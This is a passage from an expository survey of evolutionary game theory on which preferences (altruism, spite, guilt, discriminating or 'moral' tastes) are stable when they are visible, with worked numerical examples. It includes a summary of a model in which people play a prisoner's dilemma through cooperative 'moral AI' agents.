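Whether a preference is stable can depend on which other preferences are allowed. Bester and Güth concluded in 1998 that selfishness was stable in certain games with strategic substitutes, but they had allowed only preferences ranging from selfishness to altruism. In 2000, Bolle and Possajennikov showed that spite displaced selfishness in those games once spiteful preferences were allowed. Larry Samuelson complained in 2001 that work on the indirect evolutionary approach considered only a few possible preferences, chosen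 for particular games. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya responded by allowing every preference over the outcomes of the game.

With a set that wide, the modeller cannot get a result by leaving out the mutant that would overturn it. But the set also includes preferences that may never arise, such as the taste of the mutant at the bridge, who tosses a coin even against someone who always gives way. If no such person ever appears, her success in the model does not threaten the residents. A narrower set can therefore be more realistic if there is some evidence about how genes or upbringing vary, but most models include none. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), a model of farms that trade and compete to expand, at least states which social preferences mutations can produce before analysing how those preferences spread.

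### Can money stand for fitness?

The definitions compare average material payoffs. A result in money holds for genes only if each extra pound adds the same number of children on average, which is a stronger condition than richer people having more children. Suppose that lifetime incomes of 0, 2 and 4 lead to 0, 2 and 3 surviving children. A type that always earns 2 has two children. A type that is equally likely to earn 4 or 0 has the same average income but an average of only 1.5 children, so the first type spreads. The problem is smaller if people play many times and their gains add up, because luck then evens out over a lifetime.

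Money is a more natural measure of success when preferences spread by imitation. Imitation depends on whose success people notice, and a large income may be easier to notice than a large family.

A type's fitness may also depend on more than its payoff in the game. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, fitness is the material payoff minus a penalty for the mental ability needed to deceive others. In genetic evolution, the penalty reflects the energy a larger brain uses, and in cultural evolution, it reflects the time people could have spent learning other skills. A type that gets a higher payoff than its rivals in every meeting can still die out if this penalty is large enough.

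## How can non-selfish preferences raise one's own payoff?

A selfish person always makes the choice that earns her the most, given what the other player does. Someone with other goals will sometimes pass up a gain, so she can earn more than a selfish person only if others treat her differently. They may do so when they can see her preferences. This is the commitment effect, and it is how guilt raised a player's payoff in the trust game.

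Guilt in that game either changes a person's choice or does nothing. The commitment effect is easier to study when people choose how much to do something, such as work. Most of these models assume visible preferences, uniform random matching and a very large population. A rare mutant can then spread only by earning more from residents than residents earn from one another, and not by helping its own kind.

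### Two partners and their efforts

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, study pairs of people who each choose how much effort to put in. If one person's effort is *x* and her partner's is *y*, her material payoff is

π(*x*, *y*) = (*b* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*.

Here *bx* is what her effort produces on its own, and *x*² is the amount that effort subtracts from her payoff. The term *cxy* is the partner's influence, with *c* between −1 and 1. If *c* is positive, the partner's effort benefits her and makes her own effort more worthwhile. If *c* is zero, neither player affects the other.

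Each person maximises a weighted sum of her own material payoff, with weight *λ*, and her partner's, with weight 1 − *λ*. A selfish person, or homo oeconomicus, has a *λ* of 1. An altruist has a *λ* below 1, and a spiteful person, who prefers her partner to earn less, has a *λ* above 1. Equivalently, each person maximises her own payoff plus *α* times her partner's, where *α* = (1 − *λ*)/*λ*. A person with an *α* of one third would give up £1 if her partner gained more than £3 as a result.

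Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 0.5. A person's own payoff then changes with her effort at the rate 1 − 2*x* + 0.5*y*. A selfish person stops where this rate reaches zero, so she chooses *x* = 0.5 + 0.25*y*. Each unit of effort also raises her partner's payoff by 0.5*y*, and an altruist counts a share *α* of that gain. If *α* is one third, she chooses *x* = 0.5 + 0.33*y*. Solving the two partners' rules together gives the equilibrium for each kind of pair.

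| Pair | Efforts | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish people | 0.667 each | 0.444 each |
| An altruist and a selfish person | 0.727 and 0.682 | 0.446 and 0.465 |
| Two altruists | 0.750 each | 0.469 each |

The efficient outcome is for both to choose an effort of 1, which would earn them 0.5 each. Selfish partners choose less effort because neither counts the benefit her effort brings to the other.

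An altruist in a selfish population works harder than would maximize her own payoff, given her partner's effort. But her partner can see that she will work hard, and so does better by working harder too. She gains more from the partner's extra effort than she loses by overworking, so she earns 0.446, while selfish players earn 0.444 from one another. Altruism therefore spreads. Once altruists are common, a selfish newcomer earns 0.465 from them, less than the 0.469 they earn from each other, so selfishness cannot return.

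### How much altruism is stable?

A mutant's preference determines how hard she works, and her partner responds to that. Let *s* be the amount by which the partner's effort rises for each extra unit of hers. Extra effort then changes the mutant's material payoff at the rate

*b* − 2*x* + *cy* + *scx*,

where the last term is her gain from the partner's response. An altruist does not think about this response. In equilibrium she takes her partner's effort as given and stops where

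*b* − 2*x* + *cy* + *αcy* = 0.

Her concern for her partner leads her to choose the effort that maximizes her own material payoff if the last two terms are equal, or *αy* = *sx*. In a population of identical people, *x* equals *y*, so the condition becomes *α* = *s*. The stable weight on a partner's payoff therefore equals the strength of the partner's response.

The response *s* depends on the partner's altruism. Someone with weight *α* chooses (*b* + (1 + *α*)*cy*)/2, so *s* = (1 + *α*)*c*/2. Setting this equal to *α* gives *α* = *c*/(2 − *c*), or equivalently *λ* = 1 − *c*/2. When *c* = 0.5, the stable *α* is 1/3 and the stable *λ* is 3/4.

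Alger and Weibull report the same *λ* but print the stable *α* as *c*/2, which does not follow from it. A person who puts three quarters of the weight on her own payoff and one quarter on her partner's values her partner's payoff a third as much as her own, so her *α* is one third, not one quarter. In a population with an *α* of one quarter, residents earn 0.4628 from each other and a mutant with an *α* of one third earns 0.4630, so one quarter is not stable.

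The stable degree of altruism does not lead to the efficient outcome. Partners who valued each other's payoff as much as their own would both choose an effort of 1 and earn 0.5. A selfish newcomer among them would earn 0.51, because she would work less and her partner would cut effort only a little in response.

### Earning less than one's partner

*選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, 鵜野's Japanese review of Bester and Güth's article, goes through their proof that the more altruistic of two partners always earns less, unless *c* is zero. In the example, the altruist earns 0.446 and her selfish partner 0.465. Altruism need not die out as a result, because nearly all selfish people meet other selfish people and earn only 0.444. Those who meet an altruist earn more, but they are too few to raise the selfish average much.

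This argument holds only if the population is large enough. Suppose everybody meets everybody else once, and one person is an altruist. In a group of three, each of the two selfish people has one of her two meetings with the altruist and earns 0.455 on average, more than the altruist's 0.446. With these payoffs, the altruist earns more than the others only in a group of at least 13.

Spite, by contrast, can help a person earn more than her partner while lowering both their payoffs. When *c* is 0.5, a spiteful person with an *α* of −0.2 earns 0.440 and her selfish partner earns 0.433, but two selfish people would each earn more than either of them. Spite therefore fails in a large population, although it would win in a population of two. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, found conditions under which people who care about how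 their payoff compares with others' earn more than selfish people in the same game. They compared players who face each other, so their result doesn't show which type would do better in a large population whose members play in separate pairs.

### When spite spreads

Bester and Güth found selfishness stable for a negative *c* only because they restricted *λ* to between one half and 1, which rules out spite. Bolle (2000) pointed this out in a comment, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters. The formula *α* = *c*/(2 − *c*) still applies and gives a negative weight whenever *c* is negative.

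When *c* is negative, the model can describe two firms that have no production costs and choose how much to produce. Each firm's price falls when either firm produces more, but more steeply with its own output. If *b* is 1 and *c* is −0.5, the stable *α* is −0.2.

| Pair | Outputs | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish owners | 0.400 each | 0.160 each |
| A spiteful and a selfish owner | 0.421 and 0.395 | 0.161 and 0.156 |
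| Two spiteful owners | 0.417 each | 0.156 each |

A spiteful owner produces more than would maximize her own profit, because that hurts her rival. The rival expects this and cuts back, which raises the spiteful owner's price. She earns slightly more than selfish owners earn against one another, so spite spreads. Once all the owners are spiteful, they earn less than when they were all selfish. Nobody gains by becoming selfish again, because a selfish owner among spiteful ones earns 0.1558, while the spiteful ones earn 0.1563. Altruism spreads for the same reason, but it leaves this population richer.

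Alger and Weibull showed in 2012 that the pattern holds well beyond this payoff formula, if each pair of types has only one equilibrium. Some altruism is stable when efforts are strategic complements (more effort by one player makes more effort worthwhile for the other), and some spite is stable when they are strategic substitutes (more effort by one makes less worthwhile for the other). Selfishness is stable if neither player's effort changes what is worthwhile for the other.

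In Bester and Güth's formula, *c* determines both whether effort helps or hurts the other person and whether efforts are complements or substitutes, although these can vary separately.

| | More effort helps the other | More effort hurts the other |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Altruists do more, and their partners do more too, as in a joint project | Altruists hold back, and their rivals hold back too, as in an arms race |
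| Substitutes | Spiteful people do less, and others make up for it, as in cleaning a shared kitchen | Spiteful people do more, and their rivals retreat, as with the two firms |

In each case the other player's reaction benefits the person whose preference caused it. But an altruist in a shared kitchen would do more of the cleaning, and her flatmates would respond by doing less.

Altruism in these models is concern for the other player, and it may not benefit anyone else. The effort formula with a positive *c* also describes two shops that set prices, because a shop sells more when its rival's price is higher. An owner who cares about the rival shop charges a higher price, the rival raises its price too, and both earn more at their customers' expense.

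Alger and Weibull suggest that the rule could explain differences between societies. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so hunters' efforts are complements. Gatherers' efforts may be substitutes if food is scarce, since the more one person gathers, the further another has to walk. Selection could then sustain more altruism among people who live mainly by hunting than among those who live mainly by gathering. Alger and Weibull do not test this prediction, which assumes that one activity decides people's success and that hunters know how altruistic their companions are.

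### Why almost any departure from selfishness can help

A person's goals can differ from her material payoff in many ways besides altruism and spite. She might want status, enjoy work for its own sake, or overestimate her abilities. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, call any such difference a disposition. They proved that in almost every game, for almost every kind of disposition, some degree of it raises a player's material payoff when her opponent is selfish.

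A disposition affects a person's payoff directly, by changing what she does, and indirectly, by changing what the other player does. A selfish person already does what is best for her, so a small change in her behavior barely lowers her payoff. The other player's reaction to that change is also small, but it can affect her payoff much more, because the other player was not choosing with her interests in mind.

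The example with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 shows the two effects. The table compares the payoff of an altruist whose partner is selfish with the 0.444 she would earn if she were selfish too. All changes are in thousandths of a point.

| Weight on partner's payoff (*α*) | Loss from her own extra effort | Gain from her partner's extra effort | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
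| 0.33 | 3.7 | 5.5 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 36.3 | 20.4 | −15.9 |

The loss grows with the square of the altruist's extra effort, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it. At an *α* of 0.01, the gain is 47 times the loss. Departures from selfishness therefore raise the altruist's own payoff only when they are small.

A disposition usually helps in one direction only. If a little altruism pays, a little spite is harmful, and the theorem guarantees only that one of the two pays. Heifetz and colleagues' later article, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, gives a rule for the direction when every pair of types has a single equilibrium and some further conditions hold. It depends on the answers to three questions:

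- Does the disposition make people do more?
- Does doing more help the other player?
- Are the players' actions complements?

The disposition spreads if zero or two of the answers to these questions are "no", and the opposite disposition spreads if one or three are. For example, optimism about what her own output will earn makes a firm's owner produce more. That hurts her rival, and outputs are substitutes, so two answers are "no" and optimism spreads. This is why the owners in the previous section's example ended up slightly too optimistic. Altruism makes people do more exactly when doing more helps the other player, so the first two answers always match. Altruism therefore spreads when actions are complements, and spite spreads when they are substitutes.

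Heifetz and colleagues also proved that, in almost every game, selfishness will not take over the population under any selection process in which types that earn more grow faster. "Almost every" means that if the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exception would be zero. Exceptions exist, such as the effort model when *c* is exactly zero, but a slight change in the payoffs removes them.

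The theorem does not establish how large the gain will be or which degree of a disposition becomes common. In the effort model, the best possible altruist earns only about 0.4 per cent more than selfish residents, and a small disadvantage of being altruistic could cancel that gain.

It also relies on actions that people can adjust by small amounts. Slight guilt does not change what people do in the trust game, and slight concern for the other player does not make a selfish person cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In such games only a strong enough disposition changes behavior, and whether it raises one's own payoff depends on the game. Preferences must also be at least partly visible. If nobody can see that a person is an altruist, her partner does not respond to her altruism, and it only lowers her own payoff.

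### When commitment leaves everyone poorer

Commitment can do far more damage than it does in the example of the spiteful firms. Suppose two people meet, and each can either act as a hawk and fight for something, or act as a dove and share it or give way. Two hawks earn −1 each, and two doves earn 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 4 and the dove earns 0.

When two selfish people meet, each plays hawk with probability two thirds and earns two thirds on average. Suppose a few newcomers always play hawk. A selfish person who recognises one of them plays dove, because that earns 0 instead of −1. While the newcomers are rare, they therefore earn nearly 4 per meeting, almost six times what selfish people earn.

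| Share of committed hawks | Hawks earn | Selfish people earn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 in 13 | 2.46 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 10 in 13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At first the hawks raise the average payoff, because selfish people often fight each other but never fight a hawk. The average is highest when hawks make up 4/13 of the population. But hawks still earn more than selfish people then, so they continue to spread and fight each other more often. The two types earn the same only when hawks make up 10/13 of the population. Each then earns 2/13, less than a quarter of what selfish people earned before the hawks arrived.

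This population is stable against any change in the shares of the two types. If there were more hawks, they would fight each other more often and earn less than selfish people. If there were fewer, they would earn more. People who always play dove cannot enter, because both other types play hawk against them.

Alger and Weibull take the analysis behind this example from Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*. They call Hawk a bully strategy, meaning that a player who uses it earns more than an opponent who makes the best reply to it. If a game has such a strategy, a population of only selfish people is unstable when preferences are visible. Selfish people give way because it is the best they can do in each meeting, and this makes bullying profitable. If they could commit to fighting hawks, both sides would lose a point in each fight, and hawks could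 not spread.

The analysis allows only selfish people, committed hawks and committed doves. Other preferences might join the population if they could arise. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, had already studied players who inherit rules for how to treat each visible type of opponent. They found that inefficient equilibria can last and efficient ones can be unstable.

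### Managers and their contracts

People can also commit themselves by delegating a decision to somebody with different goals. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed this for firms in 1987. Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. Each owner hires a manager and decides how much the manager's bonus depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. Each manager knows the other's contract.

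If both bonuses depend on profit alone, each firm makes 3.33 units and earns a profit of 11.11. Now suppose one owner rewards her manager for revenue alone. That manager ignores the cost of production and makes 4.67 units, so the rival manager cuts output to 2.67. The first firm's profit rises to 12.44 and the rival's falls to 7.11. The rival's owner does better by also rewarding revenue. Each firm then makes 4 units and earns 8, and neither owner can gain by changing the contract.

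In Fershtman and Judd's formula, the weight on profit is 1 − (*b* − *c*)/(5*c*), where *b* is the price at which nobody buys and *c* is now the cost of a unit. The weight is zero when *b* is 12 and *c* is 2, and a higher *b* with the same *c* would make it negative.

The contract has the same effect as spite did for the owners in the earlier example. It makes a firm produce more than is best for it, which leads the rival to produce less. Both firms end up with lower profits, though their customers pay less. An owner looks for the contract that earns the most profit against the rival's contract, just as selection favours the mutant that earns the most material payoff against residents. But owners choose their contracts knowing what will follow, whereas nobody chooses a preference in an evolutionary model.

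The example undermines Friedman's argument that the firms that survive are those that maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd do not model bankruptcy, but in their market a manager told to maximise profit earns less profit than a competitor whose bonus depends on revenue. The revenue bonus raises profit only if the other firm knows about it and cuts its own output in response. If the bonus were secret, the firm would produce too much and the other firm would not cut back.

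### Delegating to a moral AI

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, November 2026) studies a commitment that people make by choosing software. Two people meet and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the other kind of agent can cooperate or defect, as its user wishes. Each person sees which agent the other is using but not the other's preferences.

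Some people are selfish and always prefer to defect. The others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and want to cooperate if the other person is likely enough to do the same. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each person 2 and mutual defection earns each person 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Conditional cooperators get an extra subjective payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at 5.

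Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if she thinks the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates. Everyone earns 1, so neither type spreads.

The moral AI changes this because a conditional cooperator who sees it knows that the other side will cooperate, so she cooperates too. Not every conditional cooperator adopts it, because one who keeps the unconstrained agent can still cooperate with users of the moral AI and protect herself from selfish people by defecting. In equilibrium, conditional cooperators find the two agents equally attractive. Here that happens when five in eight of them, a quarter of the whole population, use the moral AI.

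Average material payoffs rise from 1 to about 1.44, but selfish people receive all the gain. They defect against every moral AI they meet and earn 1.75 on average. Conditional cooperators earn 0.97, slightly less than they did when nobody cooperated. They still use the moral AI because they value the mutual cooperation it brings more than the money they lose. Their average subjective payoff doubles from 1 to 2.

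Selfishness therefore spreads. As conditional cooperators become rarer, users of the moral AI meet more people who exploit them and fewer who cooperate in return, so its use declines. Once the share of conditional cooperators falls to 20 per cent, nobody uses the AI, everybody defects and selection stops. Conditional cooperators create the demand for the moral AI, but without it their share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

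Bester and Güth's altruists also earn less than their selfish partners, but altruism spreads in their model because the partner's extra effort makes up for what an altruist gives away, and most selfish people never meet an altruist. In the AI model, selfish people respond to the commitment by defecting, and a quarter of the people they meet are using the moral AI. Only conditional cooperators respond well to the commitment, and they don't gain enough money from one another to cover their losses to selfish people.

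Ao and Wu change three features of the model to see how much the result depends on them. If people see the other side's agent only some of the time, commitment is less useful, so adoption of the moral AI stops earlier. In the example, if they see it 80 per cent of the time, adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to 25 per cent instead of 20. If the AI's constraint occasionally fails, the moral AI stays attractive for longer, because its user sometimes gets the chance to defect while others still trust the constraint. A failure rate of 10 per cent would lower the stopping point to about 19 per cent.

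The result changes most if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which agent she uses. In one equilibrium, everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people then have to cooperate to do any business, both types earn the same, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, in some cases even at population shares where nobody would adopt the moral AI in the original model.

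## What survives when any preference can arise and all can be seen?

The models in the previous section allowed only a few preferences, such as altruism and spite of various strengths. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every preference over the outcomes of a game, including a wish to lose money and complete indifference. They still assumed that players are matched uniformly at random in a very large population.

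Their result that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are visible applies to two-person games in which both players have the same finite set of actions. For these games, they also proved that an efficient outcome is stable if it is a strict equilibrium of the material game, meaning that a player who alone switched to another action would earn less. For example, in the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, mutants among residents who always play A can at best earn as much as the residents.

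### The secret handshake

The proof that inefficient outcomes do not survive uses an idea that Arthur Robson published in 1990 about the evolution of strategies. Suppose the residents of a population all play an inefficient strategy, and a few mutants arrive who have a secret handshake. Residents do not notice the handshake, so a mutant who meets one plays the inefficient strategy too. When two mutants meet, they recognize each other by the handshake and play the efficient strategy. Mutants earn as much as residents do against residents and more against each other, so they spread.

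Visible preferences can do the work of the handshake. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the moral AI example, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when a defector meets a cooperator. Selfish residents always defect and earn 1. Suppose a few mutants like to match their partner. They value mutual cooperation at 7 and every other outcome at its material payoff, so they cooperate with anyone who is more than 25 per cent likely to cooperate. They defect against residents and can cooperate with each other. If their population share is *ε*, their average material payoff is

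(1 − *ε*) × 1 + *ε* × 2 = 1 + *ε*,

while residents still earn 1. Alger and Weibull, whose survey contains this example, print 2 − *ε*, which gives the two kinds of meeting each other's weights. The mutants' lead is tiny at first and grows as they become more common.

Mutants could also settle on defecting against each other, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. They would then earn only as much as the residents. But one equilibrium in which they earn more is enough to make the selfish population unstable.

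In other games, or with other residents, a taste for matching may not be enough, so the general proof uses a mutant who is indifferent between all actions. She is willing to copy residents, whatever they do, and to play the efficient strategy with her own kind. Residents can see that she is different, but their preferences depend only on what the two players do, so they have no reason to treat her differently if she acts like a resident.

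### Which cooperators last?

Mutual cooperation is the efficient outcome of this prisoner's dilemma, but people who always cooperate cannot sustain it. A selfish newcomer recognises them and earns 4 in almost every meeting, while they earn 2 from each other.

People who like to match their partner do better, because they defect against selfish newcomers. But they still cooperate when the risk of defection is large. A newcomer who cooperates with them only 30 per cent of the time still gets their cooperation, and earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. More generally, if residents cooperate despite a risk *t* that their partner will defect, a mutant who defects with probability *t* earns 2 + 2*t* from them, which is more than the 2 earned from mutual cooperation whenever *t* is above zero.

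The only preference that can sustain cooperation against every possible mutant is therefore one whose holder cooperates only if her partner is certain to cooperate. If she strictly preferred to cooperate with a sure cooperator, she would also cooperate with a slightly less reliable partner, because her expected subjective payoff would change only slightly. She must therefore be exactly indifferent between cooperating with a sure cooperator and exploiting him. Someone who is otherwise selfish has this preference if exploiting a cooperator causes her guilt worth exactly 2, because the 4 she would earn is then worth the same to her as the 2 she gets from cooperating.

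Selfish newcomers earn 1 against these careful cooperators, and newcomers who always cooperate with them earn at most 2. Newcomers cannot average more than 2 among themselves either, so the outcome is stable.

A similar type can sustain dove play in the hawk-dove game from the previous section. She plays dove only with someone certain to play dove, and hawk with everyone else. She and a committed hawk each earn −1 when they meet, but such fights are rare while hawks are rare. Allowing every preference changes the result for that game, because the mix of committed hawks and selfish people that was stable there is inefficient, so the handshake destabilises it. Alger and Weibull conclude that stability in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's sense may require hawks and selfish people to coexist, but they call the selfish players' mix of hawk and dove efficient, although it earns two thirds against itself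 and two doves earn 2 each.

### Weak points of the theorem

The indifferent mutant is a convenient but implausible device. She has no reason to play the efficient strategy with others like her, and does so only because the test counts every equilibrium. If the payoffs in her utility function were drawn at random, complete indifference would have zero probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who simply like to match their partner can also invade selfish residents, so indifferent mutants aren't needed. But *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) considers residents who cooperate only some of the time. Its mutants also like to match their partner, but must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, given how often the residents cooperate. If such mutants never appear, an inefficient population might last.

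The careful cooperator is just as finely adjusted. She plays a weakly dominated action, meaning that defecting is never worse for her than cooperating and is better if there is any chance that her partner will defect. If people defect by accident once in a thousand meetings, and everyone knows it, she stops cooperating. Cooperators who accept a 5 per cent risk of defection would survive such accidents. To exploit them, mutants would have to defect just under one time in twenty, with partners who knew these odds, and would earn at most 2.1 instead of 2. This counts as failure under the theorem, although the threat may be remote in any real population.

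Finally, many hawk-dove games have no stable outcome, so the theorem does not predict which outcome will occur in them. In the narrow bridge example, the efficient outcome was unstable because a resident willing to toss a coin was also willing to give way every time.

### Preferences about odds

Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, traced this failure to an assumption about how people value gambles. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya assumed that people maximise expected utility, meaning they value a gamble at the average of the values they put on its results. Someone who does this and is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. Experiments have repeatedly found people whose choices break this rule, so von Widekind allowed preferences over the odds themselves.

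His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 10 while the cooperator earns 0. Because exploiting a cooperator earns so much, two players who cooperate equally often do best by cooperating two thirds of the time, which earns each 3⅔ on average. A resident who maximises expected utility will cooperate two thirds of the time only if she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and she might then cooperate every time with a mutant. In that case, a mutant who cooperates two thirds of the time earns 5⅓ on average.

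Von Widekind's resident defects unless her partner cooperates exactly two thirds of the time. With such a partner, she is willing to cooperate with any probability up to two thirds. If she cooperates with probability *y*, he earns 5*y* + ⅓, which reaches its maximum of 3⅔ when *y* is two thirds. The mutant can no longer gain, so the efficient outcome is stable.

Von Widekind proved that with these preferences every efficient strategy is stable in games with two players and two actions, so every such game has a stable outcome. In larger games a stable strategy must still be efficient, but his proof that a stable outcome exists does not apply. The resident is also as finely tuned as the careful cooperator, since she defects against someone who cooperates 66 per cent of the time. Von Widekind had to leave out some leading theories of how people treat risk, because two people who follow them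 may have no equilibrium in which both behave alike.

### More than one population

When buyers meet sellers, or employers meet employees, the two sides have different actions and payoffs, so no single strategy is best for both. Tu and Juang replace efficiency with Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody can earn more without someone else earning less. They prove that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient. Several types may coexist in each population, but every meeting must produce the same pair of payoffs, one for each side. A market with several Pareto-efficient outcomes may therefore settle on one that favours buyers or one that favours sellers.

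With two populations, a Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is always stable. This is not always true with three, because mutants can offset their losses in some meetings with gains in others. Suppose that anyone who abandons the equilibrium alone loses, but pairs who abandon it together change their payoffs as follows, whatever the third person does.

| Who deviates together | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 |
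|---|---|---|---|
| Roles 1 and 2 | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Roles 2 and 3 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Roles 3 and 1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

Every joint deviation by two players hurts one of them. But if mutants appear in all three populations and deviate whenever exactly two of them meet, each gains 2 about as often as she loses 1. They outperform the residents, so the equilibrium is not stable. Tu and Juang show that stability is guaranteed if every deviation by a subgroup lowers its total payoff. The game in the table fails this condition because each pair can raise its total by 1.

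### Preferences that depend on the partner's type

The handshake succeeds because residents do not care what type their partner is. Herold and Kuzmics changed only that assumption by allowing plastic preferences, which depend on the partner's type. Someone with such preferences may want to cooperate with one type and harm another even if both act the same way.

Herold and Kuzmics cite laboratory evidence that people care about more than outcomes. In an experiment that Charness and Levine published in 2007, each worker's wage was the amount the firm chose plus a random amount. Workers responded differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a generous firm with bad luck or a mean firm with good luck. Herold and Kuzmics note that the workers may instead have been following habits from repeated dealings, where punishing a mean employer is in the worker's interest.

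Plastic preferences can be contradictory if people care directly about each other's happiness. Suppose one person is happy exactly when her partner is unhappy, and he is happy exactly when she is happy. She is then happy exactly when she is unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by giving every type a label and defining a type by how much it likes each outcome against each label.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 4 and 1, suppose residents cooperate with one another only one time in ten. They earn 1.19 each on average, far below the efficient 2. They also want to minimise the payoffs of other types, so they defect against all outsiders. Mutants who cooperate with each other earn at most 1 from residents and 2 from their own kind. If mutants make up a share *ε* of the population, they average at most 1 + *ε*, which is less than residents earn while mutants are rare. Mutants would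 earn more than residents only if they made up more than about 16 per cent of the population from the start.

Herold and Kuzmics prove that this works in every symmetric two-person game. Any outcome that both players reach by using the same strategy can be stable if it gives them more than the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff a partner can force on a player who responds as well as she can. In the coordination game, the minmax payoff is two thirds. Residents who play B with each other and earn 1 are therefore safe if they play A one third of the time with outsiders, who then earn two thirds whatever they do. Without plastic preferences, the same residents lost to mutants who always played A. The result also holds if people occasionally fail to see each other's type.

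Such discriminating residents are stable in a stronger sense than the careful cooperator. A mutant who behaved exactly like the careful cooperator would earn as much as she does and could remain in the population. Discriminating residents punish even mutants who act just like them, because the mutants have a different label. Herold and Kuzmics find that in most games only discriminating preferences can be stable in more than a very weak sense.

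This removes most of the theory's ability to predict behaviour when preferences are visible. An earlier version of their article had the subtitle "Almost anything is stable". The result holds whatever other preferences are allowed, because these residents punish every type but their own. It requires that residents can recognise outsiders, and that outsiders are rare enough that punishing them has little effect on residents' fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, residents need to know only who is an outsider, since defection is the right punishment for all of them.

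In 2007, Kalai and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes for players who choose commitment devices that respond to one another. Each device cooperates in the agreed way with devices of the same kind and punishes any other.

Herold and Kuzmics do not explain when people would treat everyone alike. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, report an answer from a 2026 paper by Michelle Avataneo, who also allowed plastic preferences. She found that selection favours universalism, or applying the same standard to everyone, when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again. When they are likely to, it favours particularism, in which the standard depends on the partner. In Herold and Kuzmics's model, people discriminate even though no pair has a shared future, so the two models differ on what makes discrimination worthwhile.

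### Which moral preferences are stable?

One can ask whether the moral motives that psychologists describe would be stable, instead of looking for any stable preference. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) did this for a theory that bases people's moral judgements on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They represented each foundation as a particular change to the material payoffs of a two-player, two-action game, much as guilt changed the value of exploitation in the trust game.

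All five are evolutionarily stable and distinguishable from one another. Wang and Wu add that, when preferences are visible and matching is random, the five cover the whole set of stable preferences in almost all cases. This gives some support to the claim that human morality has an evolutionary basis. But fewer than five would also cover the set, so the model does not explain why people have exactly these.

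Avataneo and colleagues also found that some of the stable foundations do not leave people materially better off than selfish equilibrium play would. Under the efficiency theorem, this could happen only where selfish play was already efficient. Norman showed in 2012 that the theorem depends on how people settle on an equilibrium, which may explain the difference. Either way, a moral rule's survival is not evidence that it benefits the people who follow it.

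### Conditional cooperation from altruism alone

People can treat partners differently without having plastic preferences, because they expect those partners to act differently. Mohammad Salahshour and Iain Couzin show this in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. In their model, people differ only in the weight *δ*, from 0 to 1, that they put on their partner's material payoff, with 1 − *δ* on their own. Everyone can see everyone else's weight.

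Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *T* what a defector earns from a cooperator and *S* what that cooperator earns. Someone facing a cooperator gets a subjective payoff of *R* from cooperating and (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δS* from defecting. She therefore cooperates if *δ* is above (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *S*). By the same reasoning, she cooperates with a defector if *δ* is above (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*). There are four personalities, depending on which of these thresholds *δ* exceeds.

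| Personality | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector (below both thresholds) | Defects | Defects |
| Conditional cooperator (above the first only) | Cooperates | Defects |
| Conditional defector (above the second only) | Defects | Cooperates |
| Unconditional cooperator (above both) | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Conditional cooperators can exist only if the first threshold is lower than the second, which means *T* − *R* < *P* − *S*. Suppose the payoffs are *T* = 5, *R* = 4.5, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, which makes the thresholds 0.1 and 0.2. Someone with a weight of 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 4.25, so she cooperates with cooperators. She values cooperating with a defector at only 0.75 and mutual defection at 1, so she defects against defectors.

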